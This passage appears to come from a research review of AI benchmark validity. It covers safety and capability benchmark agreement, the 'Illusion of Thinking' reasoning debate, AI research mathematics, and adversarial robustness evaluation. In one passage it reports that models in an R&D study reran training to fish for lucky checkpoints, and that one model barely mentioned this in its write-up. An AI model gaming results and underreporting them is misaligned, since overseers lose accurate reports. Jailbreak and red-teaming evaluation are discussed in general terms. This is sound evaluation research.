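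For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues hid 20% of the answers and predicted them once with a single trait per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate trait for each benchmark. If both benchmarks measure the same property, the second trait should barely improve the predictions. They measured the improvement in AUC, which here measures how well the predictions separate correct answers from wrong ones.

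| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Two with the same capability label | 0.012 |
| Two with the same safety label | 0.032 |
| Two for reasoning | 0.016 |
| Two for knowledge | 0.002 |
| One for reasoning, one for knowledge | 0.011 |
| One for refusal, one for over-refusal | 0.062 |

All the gains are small, probably because item difficulty already predicts many answers. Still, separate traits helped almost three times as much for safety pairs as for capability pairs, which supports the result from the rankings.

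The analysis covers only the 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers, and it assumes that each measures one thing. The one-parameter formula also does not account for guessing, so a weak model's predicted chance of success can fall to almost zero, although a random choice among four options is right a quarter of the time. Desai and colleagues therefore treat a poor result as a reason to look more closely at a benchmark, not as proof that it is invalid.

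### Whether reasoning and knowledge are separate

A correlation between two reasoning benchmarks is little evidence that they measure reasoning if both correlate just as strongly with benchmarks of other abilities. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks whose scores correlate no better with each other than with a geography quiz. Such scores give no reason to infer mathematical ability rather than a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

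The capability benchmarks come close to this case. Leaving out summarisation, the average correlation between benchmarks with the same capability label was the same, to two decimal places, as between benchmarks with different labels. The item-level results agree, since a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark needed separate traits slightly less than two reasoning benchmarks did. Summarisation stood apart, perhaps partly because both summarisation benchmarks use ROUGE-2, a measure of overlapping word pairs.

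Desai and colleagues caution that they did not remove the effect of general ability, which may raise scores on many benchmarks at once. Reasoning and knowledge could be different abilities that improve together because larger training runs help both. Correlations across models cannot rule this out. A stronger test would change one ability, for instance by training a model on proofs alone, and check whether the other also changed.

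Kearns tried to separate abilities from model size and from faults in individual tests. The starting point is the latent factor model, which psychologists use for intelligence and personality:

x = Lf + e.

Here x is a list of one model's scores on p tasks, and f is a shorter list of its abilities. The table L shows how strongly each task depends on each ability. The errors e capture whatever is specific to a single task, such as an odd answer format. Principal component analysis, an alternative method, has no such error term, so quirks of individual tasks can affect its estimates of ability. Kearns kept the errors but made the abilities depend on the logarithm of the model's parameter count and made the scores follow an S-shaped curve that starts at the score expected from guessing.

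Kearns fitted several statistical models to the scores of 4,395 open language models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and logic puzzles. In the plain latent factor model, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and larger language models scored higher on it. In Kearns's full model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in the plain model was a stand-in for size. On this view, the "Artificial General Ability" that David Ilić and Gilles Gignac had reported earlier was also a stand-in for size.

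The results only partly support that conclusion. A version with the S-shaped curve but without model size already split the dominant factor into 41%, 37% and 14%, so most of the split came from the curve. All three large factors in the full model still rose with size. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the task scores directly, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the agreement, but much of it remains. The full model predicted scores on unseen tasks better than the rival method for 12 of the 19 tasks, but the average improvement was not statistically significant.

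Hardt's defence therefore holds in a limited form for capabilities. Agreement among these benchmarks is decent evidence that one model is generally stronger than another, but poor evidence that it is better at reasoning in particular.

### The effect of format

Some bias benchmarks give separate scores for gender and race, which comes close to Campbell and Fiske's original design. Scores for two different groups on the same benchmark agreed far better than scores for the same group on two benchmarks, with an average correlation 0.72 higher. If the benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias as such, one benchmark's gender score should agree best with another benchmark's gender score.

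Desai and colleagues then sorted the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal by answer format: multiple choice, free answers that must match a reference, and free answers graded by an LLM judge. SG-Bench, for example, tests refusal in two formats, and its multiple-choice version grouped with other multiple-choice benchmarks instead of with the judged tests of refusal. To separate the influence of format from that of the label, they used a regression that predicts the correlation between two benchmarks from whether they share a format and whether they share a label. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for the label. When they distinguished only between judged and other benchmarks, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the label no longer helped predict the correlation.

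This evidence is weaker than the bias comparison because the benchmarks' formats are correlated with their labels. No reasoning or comprehension benchmark in the set uses an LLM judge, while every refusal benchmark does except SG-Bench's multiple-choice version. Reasoning and comprehension benchmarks may agree with each other because of general ability, but in the second regression that agreement would appear as an effect of their shared lack of a judge. Distinguishing the two explanations depends mostly on the multiple-choice version of SG-Bench.

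Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, avoided this overlap by recombining the prompts and scoring procedures of five benchmarks of harmful behaviour. They graded 13 open models' answers to each benchmark's prompts with all five scoring procedures, for 25 combinations in total. Changing the scoring procedure typically moved a model's rate of unsafe answers more (median standard deviation 0.155) than changing the prompts did (0.099). The scoring procedure had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and they call the difference suggestive.

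The choice of prompts and scoring also affected some models' ranks more than others'. Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest models in every combination of prompts and scoring that Khan and Hadfield-Menell used for ranking. Two models modified to stop them refusing stayed among the four least safe, while one model adapted for finance moved across nine positions. Extreme cases therefore keep their order when the method changes, but most buyers will be choosing between models that are closer together.

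### Benchmarks that track another property

Correlations can also show that a benchmark is more closely related to benchmarks with a different label than to those with its own. Desai and colleagues test this by taking the benchmark's average correlation with benchmarks under the alternative label, ignoring the signs of the correlations, and subtracting its average correlation with the other benchmarks under its current label. A positive result suggests that the alternative label fits better.

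On BBQ, a model can miss the correct answer "unknown" through poor reasoning as well as bias. For BBQ accuracy, the result was 0.15 in favour of reasoning over bias, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. This matters because BBQ accuracy was the only one of the study's bias measures that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Scores on a fairness test from the DecodingTrust collection were closer to scores on knowledge tests than to scores on bias tests, by 0.14. In the fairness test, a model predicts whether a person of a given age, education, race and gender earns more than $50,000 a year, and it loses points if its answers differ between groups. A model that knows more about real income gaps may therefore score worse.

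Both results are fairly easy to obtain because the bias benchmarks agree so little with one another. Even a test only moderately related to reasoning can match reasoning scores more closely than it matches other bias scores. The comparison shows that BBQ accuracy partly measures reasoning, but not that the other bias benchmarks measure bias any better.

Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour together correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks under other safety labels, but only by 0.04 on average. Privacy and unsafe-behaviour scores have a strong negative correlation with capability, so more capable models tend to look less safe. This is partly because WMDP tests for hazardous knowledge, which a model that knows more science will probably have more of. WMDP scores also depend on willingness to answer, because Desai and colleagues counted refusals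 as wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions, so its score may understate what it knows.

Over-refusal benchmarks, which measure how often a model turns down harmless requests such as how to kill a computer process, agreed better. OR-Bench was closer to the other over-refusal tests than to tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension, by 0.52 to 0.62. The agreement may be partly due to method, since all three over-refusal benchmarks in the analysis use written replies and the same LLM judge. Replacing that judge with another did not weaken the result.

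Over-refusal is less clearly separate from refusal. Models that refuse more harmful requests tend to do worse on over-refusal, with an average correlation of −0.42. Desai and colleagues present this as a success, because researchers created over-refusal benchmarks to catch the excessive caution that refusal benchmarks reward. But a single tendency to refuse everything would also produce a negative correlation. The large gain from separate traits, 0.062, does not rule this out, because the one-parameter model's single trait cannot raise one score while lowering the other. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores of privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks for this reason, but do not mention doing so for over-refusal.

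### Properties made of unrelated parts

Desai and colleagues argue that safety benchmarks can agree only weakly without being badly made, because some properties consist of parts that need not be correlated. Their example is the Apgar score, which doctors and midwives use to assess newborns. A baby gets up to two points for each of five signs, including heart rate, breathing and muscle tone, and the total can be useful even if the signs are only weakly related.

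*A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (2025) distinguishes reflective from formative models. In a reflective model, the property causes the indicators, so they should correlate. Anxiety, for example, leads people to report both worry and poor sleep. In a formative model, the indicators make up the property, as with the Apgar score. They need not correlate, and removing one changes what the total means.

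If harmlessness is formative, meaning that its parts define it, a privacy benchmark and a hate speech benchmark can disagree without either being wrong. But neither score then measures harmlessness as a whole, and anyone who wants a total has to choose which parts to include and how to weight them. Two benchmarks for the same part should still agree, and this can be tested.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested whether benchmarks agree on ten categories of harm. All five of their benchmarks take their categories from the usage policies of major AI providers, so the definitions should be similar. For each category, they compared how well its scores agreed across benchmarks with how well they agreed with scores for other categories in the same benchmark. Agreement across benchmarks was higher for only four of the ten categories. Concrete harms such as fraud and adult content did better, while privacy,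 political campaigning and hate did not pass this test. The study covered only 13 models, so the result is exploratory, but it suggests that dividing harmlessness into narrower categories resolves the disagreement between benchmarks for only some of those categories.

Safety benchmarks for AI agents, which act through software tools instead of only answering questions, can also disagree. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that four benchmarks' rankings of 12 recent models agreed less than four random rankings would on average (a Kendall's W of 0.10, compared with 0.25).

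Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that three benchmarks ranked 18 models differently. Llama 3.1 8B ranked safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge, where a model reviews records of what other agents did, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the lowest share of any model. Its AgentHarm result may partly reflect low capability, because an agent that tries a harmful task and fails also scores as safe.

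Wang and colleagues expected the benchmarks to disagree, since they measure different behaviours. They do not think the disagreement makes any of them invalid, but they object to substituting one for another. AgentHarm did agree with a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. The correlation was 0.72 after adjustment for general knowledge, although the interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97. A formative property should produce this pattern, in which tests of the same part agree and tests of different parts agree little.

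The same study also shows that a small sample can easily mislead. Across seven models, scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

### Items on the same subject

Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, tested whether narrowing the label to a single subject removes most of the ambiguity. They used a search tool that takes a description such as "solving puzzles" and finds relevant items among about 70,000 from more than 20 benchmark suites. For subjects that already had a dedicated benchmark, they ranked eight models on that benchmark and on the items the tool found. They kept only subjects where people had rated the items as at least partially relevant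 on average.

Diddee and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Eight models form 28 pairs, so if two rankings agree on 21 and disagree on 7, tau is 0.5. Small sets of items give unstable rankings, so they also compared the full benchmark with random samples of itself. On most subjects the samples ranked the models consistently. Items from other benchmarks did too on some subjects, but on others tau was near zero or negative.

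Some of the best models on a multiple-choice test of Hindu knowledge ranked almost at the bottom on items about Hinduism from HellaSwag, which asks models to choose a plausible continuation of a text. Diddee and colleagues attribute such reversals to differences in scoring, in the skill the benchmark makers meant to test, and in whether an item requires recalling knowledge or applying it. Benchmarks for "solving puzzles" also differ in content, since one has models count coloured objects on a desk and another includes a request for help from someone new to crosswords.

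The comparison used only eight mid-sized models, which may be close enough in ability for small changes to reorder them. Diddee and colleagues searched with five wordings of each description and, according to one account of their method, scored each model on the wording that suited it best. The models may therefore not all have been tested on the same items, which could have added to the disagreement. The examples are more persuasive than the averages. One HellaSwag item that begins with how to learn about ancient Hinduism is on the right subject, but a model can complete it sensibly with very little knowledge of the religion.

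## Claims about reasoning and general ability

Two benchmarks can rank models differently even when their items cover the same subject, so a claim that a model "reasons" or is "generally" capable needs much more support than one score. A claim that a model can't reason also needs much more support than one failed test.

### The argument against general benchmarks

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no finite dataset can represent general ability, even in a single field such as vision or language. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world, but where a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

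Their main examples are ImageNet and GLUE, a collection of nine English-language tasks that its makers presented as a test of general language understanding. The GLUE team asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals and narrowed them down partly for practical reasons, such as licensing and awkward formats. They did not base the choice on a theory of language, and the tasks hardly test negation or the way context affects meaning. ImageNet's categories come from an existing database of English words and range from dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". In 2011, about 45% of its images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India.

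Understanding language also takes knowledge of the world. Raji and colleagues argue that no test can cover this knowledge because it is open-ended, whereas knowledge of a language is fairly self-contained and carries over from one text to another. Yet in 2021 Microsoft described a model's above-human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, as "an important milestone toward general AI".

Raji and colleagues accept that success on GLUE shows that a model can generalise across GLUE's own tasks. They want benchmarks to cover concrete, well-defined tasks, and they recommend other methods, such as audits and error analysis, for broader questions.

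A finite set of items can support a general conclusion if it is drawn at random from a known population, which is how a poll of 1,000 voters can estimate the opinions of millions. But nobody has a list of all language tasks to draw from, so the statistics that justify generalising to new items of the same kind don't extend to new kinds of task. Defenders of general benchmarks have to argue instead that a varied set of tests may still predict performance elsewhere.

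Benchmarks of different capabilities largely agree on which models are stronger, which is some evidence that models have a general ability. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software engineering alone, Fable leads 167 to 164. The general index correctly places both among the strongest models but would mislead someone choosing between them for programming.

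### Predictive validity

Predictive validity is evidence that a score forecasts an outcome observed separately from the test. For example, universities check whether an entrance exam predicts students' later grades.

Comparing how well tests predict a practical outcome can settle some disputes without an agreed definition. Suppose one researcher thinks reasoning means following a long procedure without mistakes, and another thinks it means finding a method for an unfamiliar problem. Each builds a test and scores 30 models. They then give the models a set of newly reported software faults and count how many each one repairs. If the second test predicts the repairs better, a software company should use that test, whichever researcher is right about the word "reasoning". The first test might better predict a different outcome, such as how well the models keep accounts.

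Newer and larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so a test is useful only if it predicts the repairs better than a model's size or release date does. The researchers should also name the outcome before making the comparison, or they could choose whichever one suits their test.

They must also agree that the outcome matters. The model that chose patients by their predicted costs, for instance, could predict those costs accurately and still be wrong about who needed care. Predictive validity therefore helps most where people disagree about an ability but agree about what it should accomplish.

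### The Illusion of Thinking

A well-known dispute about low scores began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). The paper studied "reasoning models", which write out their working at length before they answer. The researchers distrusted the usual mathematics benchmarks because the questions might have been in the models' training data. For example, models did worse on the 2025 AIME contest than on the 2024 one, although human contestants did better. This may mean that the older problems had leaked.

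They therefore used four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the model moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present.
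- In Blocks World, the model rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

A program checked every move, and each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used less text. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to nearly zero. As puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Giving the models the solution procedure for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping made no meaningful difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked "generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds".

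Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The paper attributed the failures mainly to the design of the experiment. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, as it did in the larger puzzles, but the checking program counted every attempt at these unsolvable puzzles as a failure.

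Lawsen also objected that long solutions might not fit within the models' token limits. A move takes about 10 tokens, so a list for n disks needs roughly 10(2ⁿ − 1) tokens. That is about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, but the limit for most models was 64,000. Some models also cut their lists short, stating that this was to keep the answer from getting too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several leading models nearly always wrote a correct one.

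### Scoring errors and definitions

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The collapse remained, because it had started on much smaller puzzles.

| Original result | Objection | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Models fail River Crossing with six or more pairs | The puzzles have no solution | Nothing, but models already fail with three pairs, which takes 11 moves |
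| Models fail Tower of Hanoi with 13 or more disks | The answer exceeds the space allowed | Nothing, but failures begin at seven or eight disks |
| Models fail with eight to ten disks | Models cut long answers short | Most of the result, since the first wrong move usually comes early |
| The failures reveal a limit on reasoning | The same models can write a correct program | It depends on the definition of reasoning |

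With eight disks, the solution has 255 moves and would take only about 2,600 tokens, but models typically went wrong around move 40. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the token limit and suggests that models inaccurately estimate how many tokens they have left. Such an error might explain an unfinished list of moves, but it is a poor explanation for an illegal move near the beginning.

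All-or-nothing scoring could also turn a small error rate into an apparent collapse. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it completes m moves with probability pᵐ. A model that solves five disks (31 moves) 95% of the time would then solve eight disks about 66% of the time and ten disks about 18% of the time. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved eight disks only 18% of the time. When Shojaee and colleagues removed the randomness from its output, it failed at eight disks altogether. Occasional slips at a constant rate therefore probably don't fully explain the apparent collapse.

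With the faulty puzzles excluded, much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as reasoning. For Shojaee and colleagues, reasoning includes carrying out logical steps reliably without outside help. They compare a model that uses software to a student who wants a computer to do the integration in a maths exam. Lawsen puts more weight on knowing the method, and regards a correct program as evidence of intact reasoning. Giving the models the procedure didn't help, which suggests that their difficulty lay in executing it. This result fits both views, because execution is part of reasoning under the first definition but closer to typing under the second.

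Neither side's best evidence is conclusive. Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics, and the program for Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise that a model could have memorised. The opposing evidence measures difficulty by the number of moves, which is a poor measure. Tower of Hanoi takes many moves, but each follows from a simple rule, while other puzzles require a search. In Blocks World, the instructions asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than a valid one, although the program that checked the answers accepted either.

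The three-pair River Crossing puzzle is the hardest case for Lawsen to explain because it is solvable and its solution is short. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models had seen few examples of it on the web. If so, the models' failure is evidence that they depended on familiar material, which matters under either definition.

"The Illusion of Thinking" suggested that "current approaches may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". This is partly a forecast, so later results can support or weaken it.

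### From test problems to open conjectures

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that by September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the test saturated. The 5% score was good evidence of what models could do in July 2025 but would have been a bad basis for predicting what they could do 14 months later.

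The rise alone could reflect better preparation for this kind of question. Open problems are a stronger check because they have no answer key that could leak. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom mention two famous conjectures that AI models disproved in May and July 2026. An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions.

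In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and only 21% were counterexamples, so most were general proofs. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model fully solved around 6% of them.

The mathematician Terence Tao has complained that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often leave out the cost and the amount of human help. Adamczewski and Bloom cite this complaint, and their benchmark therefore fixes 68 of Paul Erdős's unsolved problems in advance, allows $300 per problem and accepts only proofs written in the proof-checking language Lean. First Proof (2026) uses research problems that mathematicians have already solved in at most 12 pages, and had 30 experts grade the answers.

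| Test | Type of problem | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level problems with known answers | 97.6% |
| First Proof, third batch | 10 research problems with known proofs | 70% |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 open problems | 3% |

The same model scores from 3% to 97.6% on tests that people might all describe as research mathematics. The Erdős score is low partly because Bloom chose difficult problems that were still unsolved. Four other AI systems solved none of them. The model with a near-perfect Tier 4 score could therefore solve some open problems, but nobody could have predicted how many from that score.

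General benchmarks can also mislead when used to compare models. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated from such benchmarks that models with downloadable weights were about four months behind the leading closed ones. First Proof included a system built on one of these downloadable models, Kimi K3, and every answer it submitted had major errors. Reviewers judged it generally less capable than the leading model of December 2025, which suggests a much longer lag in research mathematics. This estimate is rough because it rests on ten problems and one such system, but general scores need this kind of check.

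These outcomes settle part of the dispute about reasoning. People who think reasoning requires understanding and people who think valid steps are enough can both accept a computer-checked proof. The claim of a barrier was wrong if it meant that AI systems would be unable to do original mathematics. But the proofs came from newer systems than the ones that failed the puzzles, so they don't show that the 2025 models could reason. They also don't settle whether producing a proof counts as reasoning.

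### Work that is hard to score

Mathematics and programming are unusual in that a computer can often check the result, so developers can use reinforcement learning to reward a model automatically for correct answers. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but all three concentrate on these two fields, and it warns that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

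Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They point to a study in which agents tried to answer the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but expert reviewers rejected both resulting papers. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, uses that study to argue that benchmarks with easily verified answers are too narrow to show whether AI can automate research.

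Epoch AI tried to measure how well models do open-ended research in Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). Two models each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a new training method. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

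Even the 15% figure required judgement. In a summary of the same work, Owen and Bye (2026) say that a generous assessment would give Sol 35%, but that its method slowed down training and seemed to copy earlier ones. Both models had also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better result. Fable wrote in its notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned the repeats only in passing in its final write-up. A benchmark scored from the models' reports without checking them would have recorded progress that didn't exist. The study covers only one human method, so it can't show how models would do on research in general.

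Other evidence points to improvement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Models are also improving at tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower level. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff did not find any of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

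The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the lengths of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) is a reanalysis that allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

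Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, objects that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (2026), Todd estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check. One example is a benchmark that compares models' and experts' ratings of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. On a set of realistic legal tasks, the best score rose from zero in March 2026 to about 16% in November.

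Todd and Kapoor's group may both be right, since the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks can grow while scores on both improve. Suppose scores on checkable tasks rise from 20 to 80 and scores on open-ended tasks from 5 to 20. The gap grows from 15 points to 60, but both scores have quadrupled. Todd's evidence also leaves out the parts of open-ended work that are hard to score, because measuring progress on an open-ended task requires first turning it into something that can be scored, such as agreement with experts' ratings.

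Todd's date for matching the experts is at least specific enough to test, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended evaluations as models improve. These results will be harder to agree on than a checked proof, because experts can disagree about whether a research paper is good.

The speed of research is another possible outcome. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI might account for roughly 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, models that can't complete an open-ended project alone can still speed up researchers a great deal, so failure on whole projects is a poor predictor of their usefulness as assistants. But the estimate is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration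 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

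## Harmfulness, robustness and automated judges

No procedure can establish that a chatbot's reply is harmless the way a computer can check a mathematical proof, so most researchers leave that decision to an LLM judge. In an audit from March 2026, four such judges did little better than chance on a difficult set of replies. Better judges would only partly solve the problem, because people also disagree about what counts as harm.

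### Robustness for images and for chatbots

Much safety testing measures robustness, which means that a model keeps behaving as intended when someone tries to make it misbehave. For image classifiers this has a precise definition. Let f be the classifier, x a photograph and y its correct label. The classifier is robust at x if

f(x̃) = y for every image x̃ with ‖x̃ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The left side of the inequality is the largest change to any single colour value in the picture. With ε = 8/255, no value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The limit is needed because a large enough change to the picture can change the correct label. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, the classifier is right to answer "dog".

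Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the general case as

δ*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x̃)), over all x̃ in C(x),

where C(x) is the set of permitted inputs and d measures how far the output has moved. For a classifier, d is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't. Finding the exact maximum usually takes too much computing, but researchers can bound it. A successful attack shows that δ* is at least a certain size, and a mathematical proof can show that it is no larger than another.

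The corresponding condition for a chatbot would be J(f(x̃)) = 0 for every permitted input x̃, where J is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one. Neither J nor the set of permitted inputs has an agreed definition. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that a model should never produce certain text, whatever the user types, so it makes little sense to require inputs to be close to some original. But an unlimited set includes trivial cases, such as a request to repeat a harmful sentence. Early researchers judged harmfulness by searching replies for particular phrases. Most researchers now ask another language model to judge, which Rando and colleagues call circular. A developer could filter a chatbot's replies with a model similar to the judge and get a nearly perfect score, although the filter would miss whatever the judge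 misses.

"Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate" concludes that problems in adversarial machine learning have become less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate, and that another decade of work may bring little progress. Companies also update their models without notice, so a later team may be unable to repeat a test on the same system.

The earlier research had a precise definition, but many of its evaluations were still bad. Schwinn and colleagues cite studies that broke more than 50 published defences for image classifiers, often by testing them more carefully. The definition was also narrow, since classifiers that resisted tiny changes could still fail when the colours or weather in a picture changed. But because everyone agreed on what counted as a failure, critics could prove that a defence had failed.

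Schwinn and colleagues want to recover that advantage with simpler objectives. They propose testing for a single, easily detected harm, such as whether a model will use slurs, instead of adding up toxicity, unfairness and copyright violations. Some developers never tried to stop their models from reproducing existing text, so a combined score treats a design choice as a weakness. They also propose training a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a particular hidden input. Checking whether the key appears in the output doesn't require a judge.

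Schwinn and colleagues themselves raise the obvious objection that a model can guard a key well and still give dangerous advice. People have found serious weaknesses in chatbots by hand that automated tests missed. Rando and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that the field deliberately left toy problems behind to study real ones. They accept vague targets in research that exposes an immediate danger, but want well-defined ones where the aim is scientific understanding. That division seems sensible if researchers doing the second kind of work don't advertise their results as "safety".

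### Safety in two catalogues

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) lists 195 safety benchmarks, 165 of them in English only, and records how each calculates its metrics. Three of the benchmarks report a "safety score", but each defines it differently. In one, it measures whether a model withholds forbidden information. In another, it is an equally weighted average for safety tailored to the individual user, and in the third it is a weighted score for medical safety.

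Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks reward opposite behaviour, but NESSiE tests both together. A model gets the joint point only if it withholds what it should and also supplies what the user may have. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score for withholding but zero on the joint measure. Solanke's catalogue shows that benchmarks can use the same name for different measurements, but Solanke did not count how often this happens. These differences in meaning may explain some of the weak agreement among safety benchmarks.

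Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks using ideas from safety engineering, where risk depends on how likely and how severe a harm is. They found that 170 test only risks their makers defined in advance, and 166 rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those justify the distinctions.

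A pass rate also does not reflect how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model does not refuse by the share of real conversations that contain such requests. Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of test requests about violence and extremism and 84.8% of those for sexual content, so it looks slightly weaker on violence. But in a large collection of real chats, 0.79% of requests concerned violence and 5.93% were sexual. The formula therefore gives about 1.5 unrefused requests per thousand for violence and 9 for sexual content. The paper's own table gives a much higher result for violence than for sexual content, but its figures for these two categories do not follow from the formula. The calculation assumes that real users' requests resemble the test requests, and it leaves out severity.

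### Errors before and during grading

Even after a team has chosen its definition, each stage of the evaluation adds error. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) describe the errors that come from the dataset, response generation and grading.

Most public datasets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and researchers often use only some of them, in one case 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. A larger dataset would narrow that range but would not fix prompts whose harmfulness is disputable. The widely used AdvBench has questions about drugs that are illegal only in some places, and a model that answers one may be doing what its developer intended. Over-refusal datasets have the same problem. Asking how to stab a balloon is clearly harmless, but asking for an email that resembles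 a scam, supposedly to learn the warning signs, could be harmless or harmful.

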